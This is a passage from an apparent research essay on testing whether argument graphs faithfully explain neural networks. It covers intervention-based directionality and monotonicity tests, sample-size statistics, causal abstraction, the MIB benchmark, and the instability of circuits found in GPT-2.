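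If changing a node changes the target, but the graph has no path from that node to the target, the graph is missing a path. To find where, we can hold the target's listed parents at their old values and change other nodes one at a time. If the target still changes, the graph is missing one of its parents. This test would quickly expose the residual-stream connections missing from Latent Debate's graph.

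The tests shouldn't count pairs that could never affect each other. A later layer can't change an earlier one, so a graph gets such pairs right whatever the network has learned.

The tolerance can't be 0. Normalisation lets almost every component of a transformer slightly affect almost every later one, so any graph short enough to read would fail. One option is to measure leaks relative to the effects of the listed edges. If changing a listed parent typically moves the target by 0.20, a tolerance of 5 per cent ignores movements below 0.01. The same cut-off can define "no measurable effect" in the monotonicity test. The choice of tolerance is partly arbitrary, so results at two or three tolerances are more convincing than results at one.

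Directionality can't be tested if the surrogate's author draws every possible edge, and there is little monotonicity to test if the author draws hardly any. A report on the surrogate should therefore give both results and the number of edges.

### Fifteen out of twenty

Suppose a surrogate gets the signs of 15 out of 20 edges right. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Coin flips would do that well only 2 per cent of the time, so this looks like a success. But the measured effects break down like this:

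| | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Graph has a support | 12 | 3 |
| Graph has an attack | 2 | 3 |

Since 14 of the 20 effects are positive, labeling every edge as a support would be correct for 14 edges. The surrogate differs from that baseline only on the five edges it labels as attacks. Three of those labels are correct, and random guessing would get at least three of five right half the time.

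Shuffling the labels gives a similar result. If we assign the 15 support labels and 5 attack labels to edges at random, the average score is 12, and 13 per cent of shuffles score 15 or more. The surrogate looks better if we average its success rates on positive effects (86 per cent) and negative effects (50 per cent), which gives 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for labelling every edge a support. But the rate for negative effects is based on only six edges.

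More tests would help, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how many. To estimate a success rate to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, a simple and cautious rule is:

number of tests ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95 per cent confidence, 20 tests give a margin of error of 30 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points requires 738 tests. These figures assume that the tests are drawn independently from a larger set of edges and inputs, which the researchers have to specify. Running both graphs on the same cases and analysing the differences often requires fewer tests.

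The formula also assumes that the number of tests is fixed in advance. Researchers who check as they go and stop when the result looks good need intervals designed for repeated checking, which Asiaee also provides. If each of 20 edges gets its own independent test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent among the 20 tests keeps the overall risk at or below 5 per cent.

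Simple baselines can be surprisingly strong in real experiments. Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer of a digit classifier, swapped some of their values for values from other images, and checked whether the smaller network still agreed with the original. The results, in per cent, were:

| Neurons kept | Each swapped with 10% probability | Each swapped with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
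| Those whose output varies most | 99.0 | 68.9 |
| A random half | 95.4 | 52.1 |

A random half of the neurons achieves 95 per cent agreement, so that score is not impressive. The same compressed network scores 99 or 69 per cent depending on how harsh the swaps are, so a score means little without a description of the interventions used.

Another control would be to randomise the network's weights. If the method is good, a graph rebuilt from the randomised network should also pass, since a random network still computes a function. Testing the original graph on the randomised network would be more informative. If it does about as well there as on the trained network, its edge signs probably reflect the architecture and not anything the network learned.

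Shuffling can test the strengths of edges as well as their signs. *Temporal Functional Circuits* counts a ranking of edges as faithful if deleting the top few worsens predictions more than deleting the same number at random, and deleting the bottom few worsens them less.

### Has anyone run these tests?

No published study seems to run these tests on a neural network to check an argument graph. Work on argumentative explanations more often examines the graph itself. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) proves a form of monotonicity for the semantics of its own explanations. *ARGORA* (2026) deletes an edge from a QBAF, recomputes the final claim and calls the difference a causal effect. That is correct for the graph, but it provides no information about the inside of a language model.

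The closest precedent reverses the order and uses interventions to decide which edges to draw. Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, start from a causal model, meaning a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on others. For a given input, they draw a support from one variable to another if three conditions hold while everything else stays the same:

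- raising the first never lowers the second
- lowering the first never raises the second
- at least one such change makes a difference

Attacks work the other way round. In the paper's example, a group believes that a pizzeria is really Italian if the menu spells "margherita" correctly and offers no pineapple. If the spelling is right but the menu offers pineapple, pineapple attacks "Italian" because removing it would change the verdict to Italian. The spelling gets no edge because misspelling the word would not change the verdict.

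If the spelling is wrong *and* there is pineapple, no single change helps, so "Italian" has no attackers, although both facts count against it. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations aren't meant for cases where several variables have to change together. An earlier paper, *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020), imposes a similar requirement and warns that it can leave the explanation empty.

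Edges drawn this way give information about the system being explained, whatever semantics the graph uses. But Rago and colleagues evaluate the idea only theoretically. Applying it to a network would be straightforward in principle, except that a neuron can take infinitely many values and researchers can test only some of them.

Two experiments on networks come fairly close to testing the axioms, although neither was designed to. Peacock and colleagues copied edge weights from a compressed graph back into the full network, and Lindsey and colleagues changed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the signs in their attribution graphs.

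### What do the axioms add to causal abstraction?

Mechanistic interpretability already has a general method for such comparisons, called an interchange intervention, which runs a network on one input while giving some of its inner parts the values they had on another. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and researchers think they have found where it stores the carry. They run it on 17 + 25 but insert the stored carry from 30 + 47, which is 0. If they are right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

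Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. A simple model is an abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always have matching results. An interchange intervention swaps internal values computed on one input for those computed on another, in both the model and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which both give the same output. If the two inputs are identical, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary prediction fidelity.

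A QBAF without loops is already a causal model in this sense, with arguments as variables and the semantics as their equations, so the measure applies to argument graphs unchanged. The exact version of the theory also rules out the problem with merged neurons, because it requires every way of setting a group to the same value to have the same effect.

If a graph matched all of a network's inner values under every such intervention, it would pass our three tests. The axioms are therefore weaker requirements than causal abstraction. They are useful for judging graphs that match only roughly, as nearly all do in practice. For these graphs, Geiger and colleagues define a graded version of causal abstraction that needs a measure of similarity, a distribution over interventions, a summary statistic and a cut-off, but they leave all four open. The axioms suggest a similarity measure that compares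 directions of change, and interventions that target one edge, one full set of parents or one missing path.

A monotonicity test can catch errors that output accuracy misses. Suppose a graph predicts that strengthening a supporter will raise a score from 0.62 to 0.70, but in the network the score falls to 0.55. If any score above 0.5 means "yes", both outputs are still "yes" and count as a match. The graph fails the monotonicity test, which also identifies the edge responsible.

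### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of experiment into a public benchmark with four tasks. One track tests methods for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. The other tests methods for locating where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carry, and scores the results mostly by interchange intervention accuracy.

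For a circuit, everything outside it gets values from a contrasting prompt. If m is the logit difference between two answers, then:

faithfulness = (m of circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of full model − m with everything replaced)

Suppose the full model has a difference of 4 and replacing everything brings it to 0. A circuit with a difference of 3 scores 0.75. A circuit that leaves out the attackers might reach 5 and score 1.25. The benchmark has one measure that rewards this higher score, intended for finding the parts that help, and another, called CMD, that penalises any distance from 1. Both average over circuits of different sizes. CMD suits an argument graph better, because a graph without its attackers explains a close decision poorly.

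The benchmark includes random circuits as a control. On the names task, their CMD is between 0.69 and 0.75, while the best methods score between 0.01 and 0.03 (lower is better). On the harder set of school science questions, random circuits score 0.74 and the best result is 0.18. One method connects two parts of the model when the output of one resembles the input of the other, without any intervention. It usually beats random circuits, but on the names task in Llama-3.1-8B it scores 0.83 and they score 0.74. Graphs built from similarity or relevance scores should also be compared with random graphs.

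Results for stored variables are more mixed. For the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, the best method averaged 54 per cent accuracy across layers and reached 65 per cent in its best layer, so the model may not add the way the hypothesis assumes. For a task built on the benchmark, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that filtering out components with unstable effects was particularly effective for finding circuits. If such a component's effect changes sign between prompts, a fixed attack or support edge can't describe it.

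Neither track tests attack and support labels. A circuit is a set of connections without signs, so swapping all the attack and support labels in an argument graph would leave its circuit score unchanged. The monotonicity test would check those labels.

### Can a known circuit serve as the answer key?

Several 2026 papers suggest that it is unwise to test a graph by comparing it with a circuit that researchers have already worked out, such as the 26 heads for the names task, even though this would be much quicker.

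Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 while penalising overlap with those already found. They found two for the names task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both produce the right name every time, but they share only 96 edges. The paper calls this close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different edges in total, and only 11 appeared in all 20. A graph that matched one of these circuits perfectly would look almost entirely wrong when compared with another.

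This is possible because a circuit only has to do the task by itself, while directionality requires it to include everything that affects the answer in the full model. The smallest circuit in the paper has only three edges and one attention head, yet it picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time when everything else is set to 0.

But that head is 10.7, which *lowers* the right name's score in the intact model. The head has probably lost the signals that direct its attention, so it attends to all tokens equally. It would then lower "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer in a way the full model doesn't.

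The scores that researchers use to choose between circuits can also be unreliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size on four tasks in pretrained models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on how the circuits were found, the usual faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. The average loss was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on 100 test prompts, so some of these reversals may be noise.

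The replacement value made a bigger difference. In edited circuits for a task about comparing years, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. The average loss with zeros was 25.5 points. Restoring some of the model's original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected reversals, which supports the explanation that circuits behave differently when their surroundings change. However, Geng and colleagues also replace the surroundings when they measure which circuit is better, so their measure isn't neutral. For argument graphs, this favours tests that change one parent in an otherwise intact network over tests that cut the whole graph out and run it alone.

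Passing any number of sampled tests doesn't rule out a failure on the next input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use formal verification, which calculates bounds that hold for a whole region of inputs. They applied it to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, one layer at a time. In layer 6 of GPT-2, only 2 or 3 of an autoencoder's 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words in the text, though more may stay in practice. GPT-2 also changed its own next-word prediction for 21 per cent of single-synonym swaps, so the autoencoder isn't the only source of instability.

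A graph built from such features could therefore lose many of its nodes when someone rewords the prompt. Repeating the tests on paraphrases would show how often this happens. For networks as small as those in the SpArX experiments, verification might prove that an edge keeps its sign over a range of inputs.

Models whose workings are known by design are a good place to try out the tests. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, annotated 163 components in 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. They point out that existing benchmarks score where a circuit is, not what its parts do. Researchers could work out the correct sign of each edge from the program and check whether the tests recover it. But these circuits have fewer than two components on average, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues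 found almost no interaction in most of the compiled programs they examined. Passing the tests on these models would therefore be weak evidence about a language model.
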